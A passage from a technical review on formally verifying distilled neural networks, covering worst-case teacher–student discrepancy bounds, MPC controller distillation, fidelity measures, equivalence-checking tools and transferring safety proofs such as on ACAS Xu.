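When β = 0, λ = 0 and z = x, which requires x ≤ 1. When β = 1, z = 1 and λ = x − 1, which requires x ≥ 1. Each inequality in the MPC problem adds one binary variable like β, much as each unstable ReLU does.

In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) put the teacher and student into one MILP, give both the same state x, and maximise the difference between their outputs. The maximum is the exact worst-case discrepancy over the whole region.

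The test system was a power converter with two state variables and one control input. The teacher was a robust form of MPC designed to tolerate any disturbance of up to 0.1 in the control. The student was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on 5,000 examples. Its worst-case error was 0.073, which is within the teacher's tolerance. An error in the control has the same effect on the converter as a disturbance of the same size, so the teacher's guarantee covers the student too. The student keeps the converter within its limits and brings it into a small region around the desired state. To make the converter settle exactly at that state, the engineer can switch to a simple linear controller inside the region.

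The student's error uses up 73 per cent of the teacher's tolerance, leaving 0.027 for real disturbances.

### From a small error to a stable loop

Ordinary MPC has no built-in tolerance, so the developer has to work out how much error it can withstand. Fabiani and Goulart start from V(x), the teacher's optimal cost from state x. Under the teacher, V shrinks at every step by at least a factor γ < 1. If the student's error is at most ε, it adds at most c·ε, where c depends on the plant and on how fast V varies. Therefore

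V(xₖ₊₁) ≤ γ·V(xₖ) + c·ε,

and V eventually falls to about c·ε/(1 − γ) or less. If ε is below a limit ζ, the system stays within its constraints and ends up close to the desired state.

The system may not reach the desired state exactly, because a constant error of ε (the student's output minus the teacher's) can keep pushing it away. To reach that state, the error has to shrink in proportion to the distance from it. Fabiani and Goulart therefore also require the error's Lipschitz constant to be below a limit ϑ near the desired state. They compute this constant with another MILP.

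They tested both conditions on chains of two to four masses joined by springs, with four to eight state variables. The students had 40 to about 70 hidden ReLUs.

| Case | Worst-case error | Limit ζ | Time | Lipschitz constant of error | Limit ϑ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 | 1.52 | 13 s | 0.17 | 0.19 | 8 s |
| b | 0.007 | 1.78 | 225 s | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.8 s |
| c | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1,179 s | 1.49 | 0.14 | 278 s |
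| d | 0.009 | 0.72 | 825 s | 0.04 | 0.12 | 43 s |
| e | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1,083 s | 0.001 | 0.12 | 36 s |
| f | 0.031 | 0.47 | 2,126 s | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1,371 s |

All six students met the limit on the worst-case error, most of them easily, but c and f failed the Lipschitz condition. A student can stay close to its teacher and still have the wrong slope, for example by zigzagging around the teacher's output. Students c and f performed almost exactly as well as MPC in simulation, so the failure is due more to a conservative test than to bad controllers. The errors are exact, but Fabiani and Goulart estimated some of the quantities that ζ depends on numerically, so the limits, and therefore the certificates, aren't fully proved.

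Schwan and colleagues found the Lipschitz condition even harder to meet on another plant, a mass that the controller pushes along a line. None of the ReLU students they trained met both conditions, and the Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude above the limit.

They therefore tested directly whether V falls at every step when the student is in control. A function that is positive away from the desired state and always falls is a Lyapunov function, and it proves that the system settles there. Most of the students passed, including some too inaccurate for Fabiani and Goulart's weaker condition. A piecewise-linear student of the power converter also passed, despite a worst-case error of 0.24. Requiring a small discrepancy can thus reject students that stabilize the plant.

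The direct test has a nonconvex quadratic objective, which generally makes it harder to solve than an MILP, although it was faster on the larger problems tried. The Lyapunov argument holds only for starting states from which the system stays inside the tested region, and Schwan and colleagues could provide a guarantee for only a small part of that region. For all their methods, solving time grew exponentially with the number of units in the student. It also grew with the prediction horizon, because a longer horizon adds inequalities to the teacher.

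### How large the student has to be

Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, derive widths and depths that are sufficient for a ReLU student to inherit the stability of linear MPC. They build on a general theorem about approximating continuous functions. For a function of n variables with a fixed Lipschitz constant, a ReLU network of width N and depth D can achieve an error proportional to

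(N²·D²·ln N)^(−1/n).

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error means multiplying N·D by 2^(n/2), which is 4 for four state variables and 32 for ten. A controller that takes camera images as input has thousands of inputs, so developers may prefer to verify a student that takes the underlying state.

Li and You reduce the required network size by allowing larger errors far from the desired state, where the teacher's cost falls quickly enough to offset them. The size then grows much more slowly as the developer requires the system to settle closer to that state.

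The student must also respect the limits on the control. If the teacher commands the maximum value of 1, a student with an error of 0.05 might command 1.05. Li and You clip the training targets to a narrower range, here −0.95 to 0.95, so that a student within 0.05 of its target always stays within the limits. Fabiani and Goulart instead clip the student's output, which never increases the error because the teacher's output is already within the limits.

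The size bounds show that a suitable network exists, but Li and You leave open whether training will find it. A developer therefore still has to compute the trained student's error.

### Teachers that are not piecewise linear

The exact MILP works because both controllers are piecewise linear. An MPC controller for a nonlinear plant generally isn't piecewise linear, and neither is a tanh controller, so bounding the discrepancy in either case requires another method.

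Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, choose the permitted error ε before training. They treat it as a disturbance and design the teacher to tolerate it by planning with narrower limits on the state. The margin needed n steps ahead follows the accumulation formula given earlier. In the example given with that formula, the margin would be 1.87 after 20 steps, which might leave the teacher with no permissible plan.

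They then use Lipschitz constants to guarantee that the student's error stays below ε. In its simplest form, the argument assumes that every state lies within a distance r of some training state, and that the student's error on the training states is at most η. Moving from the nearest training state changes the teacher's output by at most L_t·r and the student's by at most L_s·r, so the error everywhere is at most

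η + (L_t + L_s)·r.

This needs no MILP and works for both smooth and ReLU networks, but it requires a lot of data. If L_t + L_s = 10, ε = 0.1 and the student fits the training data perfectly, r can be at most 0.01. If each of four state variables has a range of width 2, a regular grid then needs 100 values per variable, or 100 million training states. Halving L_t + L_s would reduce that number by a factor of 16, so flatter controllers also make this kind of guarantee much easier to obtain.

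## Measuring how far the student departs from the teacher

The control guarantees in the previous section require a bound on the student's error over a whole region. Most distillation papers report a weaker measure, often only the student's accuracy. The table ranks five measures from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | How often the student is right | Whether the two networks make the same mistakes |
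| Agreement on test inputs | How often both choose the same class | How far their scores differ, and what happens on other inputs |
| Mean squared error | The typical size of the difference | Rare large errors |
| Largest error found by search | A lower bound on the worst case | Worse inputs that the search missed |
| Proved worst-case discrepancy (ε) | An upper bound for every input in a region | Inputs outside the region, and rounding in the deployed networks |

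### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy compares the student with the true labels, not with the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's retained score shouldn't be the default evidence that distillation has worked. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) shows why with a control experiment on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The teacher and all the students were ResNet-18 networks, which normally use ReLUs. Some students learned from the labels alone, and others partly from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability.

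| What the students learned from | Test accuracy (%) | Disagreement with the real teacher (%) | Average distance from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 95.2 | 4.5 | 0.063 |
| Labels and the real teacher (weight 0.9) | 95.4 | 4.2 | 0.059 |
| Labels and the fake teacher (weight 0.1) | 95.7 | 4.2 | 0.144 |

The fake teacher provides no information about the images, yet its students were the most accurate. They also matched the real teacher's predicted class as often as the real teacher's own students did, and only their probabilities were clearly different.

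Two accurate classifiers agree wherever both are right, whether or not one learned from the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares each student with a second student distilled from an unrelated teacher. The second student often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as the first student did.

Distillation can have a clearer effect. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher on heavily altered TinyImageNet images. Students with the same architecture disagreed with the teacher on 19.6 per cent of test images when they learned from labels only, and on 13.6 per cent after distillation. Agreement rose most, by about 12 percentage points, on images that the teacher got wrong. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this copying of errors as a safety risk, though it is an advantage in a surrogate.

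Agreement also ignores the sizes of the scores. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' probabilities takes every class into account. In particle-physics experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, distillation lowered this divergence for all 30 teacher-student pairs, by more than half on average. The divergence fell least for the shallowest students. Like agreement, though, it is an average over test inputs.

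### Students that could have copied their teachers

A student may differ from its teacher because it is too small. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues ruled out that explanation by giving the student the same architecture and activations as the teacher. When both were LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, they agreed on over 99 per cent of test images of handwritten digits. When both were ResNet-56, normally a ReLU network, they agreed on less than 80 per cent of CIFAR-100 test images, even after the researchers added synthetic training images.

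They then looked for the cause of the disagreement. Training on more varied images raised the student's agreement with the teacher only slightly. With an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, the best data augmentation gave 86 per cent agreement, compared with 84.5 per cent for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. Using a larger student also made little difference.

The student didn't even match the teacher on the images used to train it. For a ResNet-20 pair, agreement on the training images was 79 per cent after 300 passes through the data and 83 per cent after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement, but training didn't find them. When the student started from a mix of 37.5 per cent teacher weights and 62.5 per cent random weights, agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent. With 25 per cent teacher weights or less, the student got stuck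 in a worse solution. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was optimisation.

Stanton and colleagues found that closer agreement with the teacher doesn't always make a student more accurate. Later, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* reported a strong positive correlation between gains in agreement and gains in accuracy when the student trains on only part of the teacher's data. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance.

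The evidence on temperature also conflicts. Stanton and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more at a temperature of 4 than at 1, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures made students less like their teachers. The loss printed in the second paper omits the factor T², which keeps the teacher's influence on training from shrinking as the temperature T rises. The labels may therefore have dominated training at high temperatures, which would explain at least part of the difference.

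A small ReLU student can't start near a smooth teacher's weights because the two networks have different shapes. The full-size ReLU copies of GELU networks described earlier start from the teacher's weights, which makes it easier for them to match the teacher.

### From the average error to the largest

For numerical outputs, developers usually report the mean squared error, as Shriver and colleagues did for R4V. The largest error possible at a single point for a given average depends on how quickly the difference between the networks' outputs can change and on the number of inputs.

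Suppose the inputs fill a box with sides of length 1 evenly, and the difference has a Lipschitz constant of L. An error that peaks at E and falls off as steeply as possible forms a cone of radius E/L. If the cone fits inside the box, it contributes

2·Vₙ·Eⁿ⁺² / ((n + 1)(n + 2)·Lⁿ)

to the mean squared error, where n is the number of inputs and Vₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. With L = 10 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, the typical error is 0.01. But the peak could be 0.11 with one input, 0.37 with two and 1.7 with five. With five inputs, the cone covers only about one input in 1,400, so a random test set of 1,000 inputs has a 48 per cent chance of missing it completely.

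More training data is not a general remedy. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) prove in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* that guaranteeing a small error on every input requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with both the depth of the network and its input dimension. Their result holds for any training method when the function to be learned may be any ReLU network of a given architecture.

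For both smooth and ReLU networks, a developer can search for inputs where the student and teacher differ widely by using gradient ascent on their squared difference. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, recorded the range of values inside a GELU network for CIFAR-10 images, then tested whether other images went outside it. None of the images in a separate test set did, but when the researchers searched over small rotations and noise, they found violations for 46.7 per cent of the same images. For a smaller network, the figure was only 0.1 per cent. They measured ranges inside one network, not differences between two, but any maximum estimated from samples can likewise be too low.

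A search can disprove a claimed ε by finding an input with a larger error. If it finds none, a larger error may still exist.

### Merging the two networks

To prove an upper bound, a verifier has to consider both networks together. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, combine them into one network whose output is the difference. Let the teacher have L layers and the student S, including the output layers, with S no larger than L. Using t and s for teacher and student, the merged network has these layers:

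- **Layer 1** stacks the weight matrices W_t⁽¹⁾ and W_s⁽¹⁾ on top of each other, so that both networks receive the same x.
- **Layers 2 to S − 1** put each pair of matrices in diagonal blocks, [W_t 0; 0 W_s], so that neither network affects the other.
- **Layers S to L − 1** continue the teacher's computation and carry the student's last hidden values forward unchanged.
- **Layer L** applies both output layers.
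- **Layer L + 1** has the weights [I −I], where I is the identity matrix, and therefore outputs t(x) − s(x).

Biases are stacked in the same order as the weights. If the student uses ReLUs, the carrying step needs no new kind of unit, because the student's hidden values are never negative and a ReLU passes them through unchanged.

Take as the teacher the small network from the first section, t(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), for x between −1 and 1. Let the student be s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1.9x − 0.9). The merged network has four hidden units and the output

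ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.9x − 0.9).

An exact verifier finds that this difference lies between 0 and 0.05, with the maximum at x = 0.5, so ε = 0.05. Computing each network's range separately gives a much looser bound. The teacher's output lies between 0 and 0.5 and the student's between 0 and about 0.47, so subtracting the ranges shows only that the two outputs differ by at most 0.5.

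Xiang and Shao used the merged network to compare the ACAS Xu networks (six layers of 50 ReLUs) with students that had two layers of 10. Across 27 pairs, ε ranged from 0.0013 to 0.184, with a median of 0.0063. For 18 pairs, it was small enough to transfer a safety proof to the teacher. They also trained a student of the same size to imitate a random ReLU network with five layers of 50 units, and obtained ε = 26.1. An ε is meaningful only relative to the size of the outputs and the margin of the property.

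### Equivalence of two ReLU networks

Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in it. They are top-1 equivalent if their predicted classes always match. Neither property implies the other. The scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 but give different classes, while (10, 0) and (1, 0) differ by 9 but give the same class.

For ReLU networks, finding a violation of ε-equivalence is NP-complete, and proving that no violation exists is coNP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check because, once the on-off state of every unit is known, both networks are linear and a linear program can test whether their outputs differ by more than ε. The problem is hard in general because it includes ordinary verification as a special case. If the student always outputs zero, proving ε-equivalence means proving that the teacher's output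 stays between −ε and ε. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete.

These are worst-case results, and some pairs are much easier than others. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, exploits similarity between the networks by bounding their difference at every layer. If Δ is the difference between the teacher's and student's values entering a layer, and y_s is the student's value, then the difference after the linear step is

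W_t·Δ + (W_t − W_s)·y_s + (b_t − b_s).

If the weights and biases are similar, the last two terms are small. At each ReLU, the tool checks whether the unit is on, off or unstable in each network. If both are off, the difference becomes zero, and if both are on, it stays the same. For some other combinations, the tool has to approximate the difference. It stores all these quantities as zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1. The shared variables preserve some of the relationships between quantities that plain intervals lose.

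In the example above, the first hidden units of the two networks are identical, and the inputs to the second units differ by 0.1x − 0.1, which lies between −0.2 and 0. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so the outputs of the two networks differ by at most 0.2. Splitting the input range at 0 and 0.5 tightens this bound to the exact maximum difference, 0.05. VeryDiff also splits the input region when its first bound is too loose.

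Teuber and colleagues tested the tool on pairs of ReLU networks in which the second was a pruned version of the first, sometimes with further training. The figures show how many ε-equivalence questions each tool proved or refuted.

| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved | ACAS Xu, refuted | MNIST, proved | MNIST, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
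| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

On ACAS Xu questions that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN. On MNIST, it proved about 15 times as many equivalences as a version of itself that bounded each network separately and then subtracted the bounds. α,β-CROWN found more of the MNIST counterexamples, probably because it has stronger attack methods. VeryDiff isn't guaranteed to finish, because it splits only the inputs, not the individual units.

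Tracking the difference didn't help with top-1 equivalence. If a region contains a point where the teacher switches from one class to another, the student has to switch at exactly the same point, and a bound on the difference can't establish that unless the bound is zero. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring the student to match the teacher's class only where the teacher's confidence is at least δ. At such inputs, the teacher's top score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 2.2 for δ = 0.9, so a small enough difference can't change the class. On pruned ReLU networks for classifying particle jets, VeryDiff proved 77 such properties and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

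A distilled student usually isn't similar enough to its teacher for this method to work well. It has fewer layers, whereas VeryDiff requires both networks to have the same depth. Its weights also come from separate training, so its fifth unit needn't correspond to the teacher's fifth unit. *SimCert* (2026), which tracks differences in the same way for compressed networks, also relies on the weights being close. For a small student, the developer generally has to analyse the merged network without tracking differences.

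### When the teacher is smooth

If the teacher uses tanh or GELU, so does the merged network, and an exact ReLU verifier cannot process it. This is more than a limitation of current tools. A student that always outputs zero is ε-equivalent to a tanh teacher exactly when the teacher's output stays within ε of zero, and as the first section explained, no known algorithm is guaranteed to settle every such question.

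The developer doesn't need the exact maximum. On a closed, bounded region, a method that keeps refining its bounds will eventually prove any ε above the true worst-case discrepancy, but getting close to that discrepancy can take a lot of computation. For example, if the teacher is tanh(x) and the student returns x clipped to between −1 and 1, the largest difference for inputs from −3 to 3 is 0.238, at x = 1 and x = −1. The table shows what interval arithmetic proves if it bounds the two functions separately on each piece of the input range and subtracts.

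| Pieces | Proved ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.284 |
| 600 | 0.243 |

A single input divided into 600 pieces is easy to handle, but dividing each of five input ranges into 600 would produce almost 80 trillion boxes. Additional layers would loosen the bounds, which would require even more boxes.

Interval arithmetic is simple enough for a computer to check every step. LeanCert's *Model Distillation Verification Example* uses it in the proof assistant Lean to prove that a teacher and student differ by at most 3 for all inputs between 0 and 1. Each network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The example's description doesn't specify the activation functions. The bound is loose because LeanCert computes the two output ranges separately, as in the table. The method could also handle tanh, given proved bounds on the function.

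Even a machine-checked ε may apply only to networks with exact arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that a deployed network can return different values for the same input, depending on its computing environment, and that a full guarantee has to cover all of those values. For a surrogate, ε must therefore also include the deployed teacher's rounding errors.

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method for smooth networks, can use tighter bounds than intervals. To prove a given ε, it would have to show that both ε − (t − s) and ε + (t − s) are positive for each output. But the merged network contains every smooth unit of the teacher and the student's ReLUs. If GenBaB can bound the difference tightly, it can probably verify many properties of the teacher directly. The student is then useful mainly if the developer can compute ε once and reuse it for many properties, or if the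 difference is easier to bound than the teacher's output.

The second case can arise when the two networks have matching units. Kern and colleagues extended VeryDiff's approach to compare GELU networks with copies that use polynomials in place of GELU. They needed the copies because the encryption scheme they study allows only addition, multiplication and rearrangement of data. Each copy keeps the original weights, so the only new error at each unit is the gap between GELU and its polynomial, and the method tracks how these gaps spread through the network. Polynomials of higher degree can make the gaps smaller. Kern and colleagues also prove that smooth activations are better suited to this approximation than ReLUs, although ReLUs are better suited to exact verification.

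A similar calculation could bound the difference between a GELU teacher and a ReLU copy of the same size. GELU and ReLU differ by up to 0.17 at each unit, so if 100 units feed into a unit in the next layer with weights of 0.1, the total difference there could reach 1.7. Gradually hardening GELU towards ReLU before the swap, as Pérez-Corral and colleagues did, doesn't help here, because the bound has to compare the copy with the original teacher.

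If c is the full-size ReLU copy, then

‖t − s‖ ≤ ‖t − c‖ + ‖c − s‖.

The second term compares two ReLU networks, so an exact verifier could in principle compute it. But c is as large as the teacher, which may make the calculation infeasible. This two-step method appears to be untested, and no one seems to have published a proved ε between a tanh or GELU teacher and a small ReLU student.

### Retraining on the worst inputs

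When ε is too large, the developer can retrain the student on the inputs where it differs most from the teacher. Chen and colleagues used this method to cut ε between two ReLU networks from 0.107 to 0.069. They tested only one pair and didn't compare against the same amount of extra training on ordinary inputs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the choice of inputs.

The claim that distillation itself minimises ε doesn't hold, because the loss is an average over training inputs, and a lower average can come with a larger maximum. Suppose student A is wrong by 0.1 on each of ten inputs, and student B is wrong by 0.3 on one and exact on the other nine. B has a lower loss under mean squared error, 0.009 against 0.010, so distillation would favour it even though its largest error is three times as large.

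The mean squared error limits the largest error on the training inputs, but only weakly. With N inputs, the largest error is at most √(N × mean squared error), and it reaches that size when all the error falls on one input. This limit is zero only if the mean squared error is zero, and Stanton and colleagues' experiments show that training often ends with the error far above zero. Even a perfect match on the training inputs leaves the rest of the region unchecked.

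Student A would have the lower loss if errors were raised to the eighth power instead of squared, because large errors would dominate the average. This loss would still measure errors only on the training inputs, so the developer also needs a way to find new inputs.

In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin automate such a search for ReLU networks that must satisfy a property. A verifier looks for a counterexample, the program changes the counterexample's output to the nearest permitted value, and training continues with the corrected example and others sampled around it. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample remains. Zavatteri and colleagues expect it to end with high probability but warn that it may run for a very long time or even forever.

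In distillation, the property would be that the student stays within ε of the teacher, and the teacher's output would provide the correction. Retraining can make the student worse on other inputs, so the developer has to recompute ε after every round. With a smooth teacher, gradient search can find the bad inputs quickly during training, and the developer can leave the slower step of bounding the merged network until the search stops finding errors above the target.

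## What a proof on the student establishes about the teacher

### When the student replaces the teacher

When the student replaces the teacher, a proof about the student applies directly to the network in use, so the worst-case discrepancy ε isn't needed. But engineers have to repeat on the student any tests they ran on the teacher, such as hours of simulated driving, because the student is a different function.

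The remaining gap is floating-point rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters for a fast robustness check. The check certifies an image if the predicted class leads every other class by more than a Lipschitz constant allows that lead to change within the permitted distance. Murray searched for certified images whose predicted class still changes in 32-bit arithmetic. On three ordinarily trained ReLU classifiers, the search found such images only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the standard distances of 0.14 to 0.3, it found none among the certified test images.

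Rounding can still matter if someone tampers with the weights. Murray added a million to every bias in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in floating point it multiplied the rounding errors by about a million. The search then refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 370, or 7.9 per cent, on CIFAR-10. Exact verifiers may be more vulnerable to rounding errors than this check. The check overestimates the network's sensitivity, which leaves some slack, whereas an exact verifier can prove a property that holds by a tiny margin. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, an attacker can build a network that misbehaves only under a particular order or precision of arithmetic operations.

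Murray bounds how far the rounded outputs can stray from the exact ones anywhere in the region, and requires that much extra lead. The method covers ReLU and other activations that computers evaluate without rounding, but not tanh or sigmoid, which is another practical reason to deploy a ReLU student. The same reasoning applies when the student is used as a surrogate, with the teacher in place of the rounded network.

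### Rules for transferring a result

Suppose the teacher t stays deployed, and the developer has proved that each of its outputs differs from the student's by at most ε at every input in a region. Many properties have the form c·y ≤ b, where y is the vector of outputs, c is a vector of fixed weights and b is a limit. For any input x in the region,

c·t(x) = c·s(x) + c·(t(x) − s(x)) ≤ c·s(x) + ε·‖c‖₁,

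where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of c's entries. If the student satisfies the property with a margin of at least ε·‖c‖₁, the teacher therefore satisfies it too. No smaller allowance is safe when ε is the only known fact about the difference, because the teacher could differ from the student by exactly ε in every output, each time in the harmful direction. (If ε bounds the Euclidean distance between the output vectors, the Euclidean norm of c replaces ‖c‖₁.)

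For a class label, the condition compares two scores, so c contains one 1 and one −1 and the allowance is 2ε. With ε = 0.3, if the student scores two classes 2.5 and 2.0, the teacher could score them 2.2 and 2.3 and so pick the other class. If the student's lead is 0.7, the teacher's lead is at least 0.1. To establish that the teacher is robust around an image, a proof on the student has to show that the student's lead exceeds 2ε throughout the region.

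Teuber and colleagues consider confident predictions, those with a probability of at least 0.9. These have a lead of at least 2.2, so any ε below 1.1 is small enough.

If the student violates the property at some input x, with c·s(x) exceeding b by more than ε·‖c‖₁, the teacher also violates it at x. The developer can also check x by running the teacher on it, which takes one evaluation and doesn't require ε. If the teacher satisfies the property at x, it may still violate it elsewhere in the region.

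The largest values of c·y for the student and the teacher can differ by up to ε·‖c‖₁. If the student's largest value is less than ε·‖c‖₁ above or below the limit, the student's result doesn't determine whether the teacher exceeds the limit.

### A tanh teacher and its clipped student

Take again the teacher t(x) = tanh(x) and the student that clips x to between −1 and 1, here written with ReLUs:

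s(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

The gap shrinks as x moves above 1 or below −1, so ε = 0.238 for all real inputs. There is one output and c is 1 or −1, so the allowance is also 0.238.

| Property | Student's worst value | Student's margin | What follows for the teacher | Teacher's worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.9 for x ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Property holds | 0.462 |
| At least 0.9 for x ≥ 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Undecided | 0.762 (property fails) |
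| At most 0.95 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 | −0.05 | Undecided | 0.762 (property holds) |
| At most 0.7 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 | −0.3 | Property fails | 0.762 |

In the second row, the student satisfies a property that the teacher violates. A developer who ignored ε would certify the teacher even though it outputs only 0.762 at x = 1. In the third row, the student violates a property that the teacher satisfies, so the student's counterexample is a false alarm.

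The mean squared error can't replace ε. It is about 0.012 on inputs from −2 to 2, so the typical error is about 0.11. The student satisfies the property "at least 0.85 for x ≥ 1" by a margin of 0.15. An allowance of 0.11 would therefore suggest that the teacher satisfies it too, but the teacher outputs only 0.762 at x = 1.

The developer gives the verifier a stricter limit, b − ε·‖c‖₁. A proof that the student meets this limit also proves that the teacher meets the original limit, b. However, a counterexample to the stricter limit may not violate the original one. For the last property in the table, the stricter limit is 0.462, and the verifier might return x = 0.5, where the student outputs 0.5 and the teacher 0.462, both well below the original limit of 0.7. A second run with the looser limit b + ε·‖c‖₁ would find an input, such as x = 1, where the teacher must violate the original limit.

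### Making the allowance smaller

A single ε does not show whether the teacher is above or below the student. For x ≥ 0, the tanh teacher is never above its student, so any upper bound proved for the student on those inputs also holds for the teacher without adjustment, and only lower bounds need to be loosened by 0.238.

The allowance ε·‖c‖₁ also treats errors in different outputs as independent. Suppose the teacher's scores are all 5 higher than the student's. Then ε = 5 and the allowance for a class label is 10, although both networks have the same differences between scores and always choose the same class. The developer can avoid this by replacing the merged network's final weights [I −I] with [c −c] and bounding c·(t − s) directly. The resulting bound never needs to exceed ε·‖c‖₁ and can be much smaller.

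The size of the region matters too. The first property in the table needs only the inputs up to 0.5. Splitting the region can settle the two undecided properties as well:

- For 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.9, the teacher is at most the student, which is at most 0.9. For 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1, the teacher is at least 0.183 below the student, so it is at most 0.817. The limit of 0.95 therefore holds throughout.
- For 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.05, the teacher is at least 0.218 below the student's output of 1. It is therefore at most 0.782, which disproves "at least 0.9".

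But bounds this detailed almost describe the teacher itself, so computing them may leave the student with no purpose.

Training a more robust student doesn't avoid the problem. A robust student has to disagree with a fragile teacher somewhere in the region, so ε is at least half of the student's smallest lead in that region. Widening that lead raises this lower bound on ε.

### The ACAS Xu test

Xiang and Shao tried this kind of transfer on the 27 ACAS Xu pairs from the previous section. The teachers were ReLU networks with 300 hidden units, and the students had 20. The property they checked, φ₃, forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For each pair, they enlarged the set of forbidden outputs by ε and checked whether the student could produce an output in the enlarged set. They also verified every teacher directly. Adding up their results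 by outcome gives the following totals.

| Outcome on the student | Networks | Range of ε | Time to verify teachers | Time to verify students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof transfers | 18 | 0.0013–0.0254 | 446 s | 7 s |
| Undecided, teacher safe | 6 | 0.0369–0.1838 | 1,783 s | 4 s |
| Undecided, teacher unsafe | 3 | 0.0018–0.0067 | 9 s | 2 s |

Checking the students settled two-thirds of the cases, but mostly the easy ones. The other nine teachers still needed direct verification, which took about 1,790 seconds. Adding the student checks brings the total to about 1,805 seconds, roughly a fifth less than the 2,240 seconds needed to verify every teacher directly.

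The teachers that were hard to verify also tended to be hard to imitate. The five that took longest to verify were all among those the students left undecided, and all six of the safe but undecided teachers had a larger ε than any teacher the students settled. This is probably because networks with many linear pieces in the region take longer to verify and are harder to copy with 20 hidden units. If this pattern is general, students will help least with the teachers that are hardest to verify, which are the ones developers most need help with.

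Xiang and Shao's test could prove a teacher safe but not unsafe, so it left the three unsafe teachers undecided even though their students were accurate. Running each of these teachers on its student's counterexample might have settled their cases almost instantly, but would have saved only nine seconds.

The saving also leaves out the time to compute ε, which the paper doesn't report. The merged network used to compute ε contains the whole teacher plus the student, so if Xiang and Shao used the same method and inputs as in the direct verification, computing ε probably took at least as long. In that case, using students for this one property was slower overall than verifying the teachers.

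### Reducing the teacher without a separate ε

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, build the error into the small network. They remove units from the original network instead of training a student, and replace those units with ranges certain to contain their contributions.

Suppose three sigmoid units output between 0.98 and 1 for every input in the region. They feed a unit in the next layer with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, so their combined contribution lies between 1.96 − 1 + 0.49 = 1.45 and 2 − 0.98 + 0.5 = 1.52. The method deletes the three units and adds the range from 1.45 to 1.52 to the next unit's bias. For each input in the region, the reduced network produces a range of outputs that contains the original network's output. If none of these ranges includes an unsafe output, the original network is safe on the region.

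The method works for sigmoid, tanh and ReLU networks. A tolerance sets how widely a unit's output may vary before the method has to keep the unit. On a sigmoid network for MNIST with six layers of 200 units and a pixel radius of 0.005, Ladner and Althoff obtained these results:

| Tolerance | Units remaining | Proofs retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% |

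More aggressive reduction widens the ranges, so fewer properties can be proved, just as a smaller student tends to have a larger ε. But the remaining units are still sigmoids, so the reduced network isn't piecewise linear and an exact ReLU verifier can't process it. A proof that the reduced network is safe also holds for the original, but an unsafe output of the reduced network may not correspond to any output of the original.

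### How the error grows in a closed loop

When the teacher is a controller, the difference between its output and the student's affects the machine at every step. The developer can treat the teacher as the student plus an unknown disturbance of at most ε, and prove that the machine stays safe under every such disturbance. Schwan et al. and Alsmeier et al. use the same idea in reverse, since they start with a guarantee about the teacher and want to deploy the student.

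To see how the error accumulates, run two copies of the system from the same state, one controlled by the teacher and one by the student:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, t(xₖ)),  zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, s(zₖ)).

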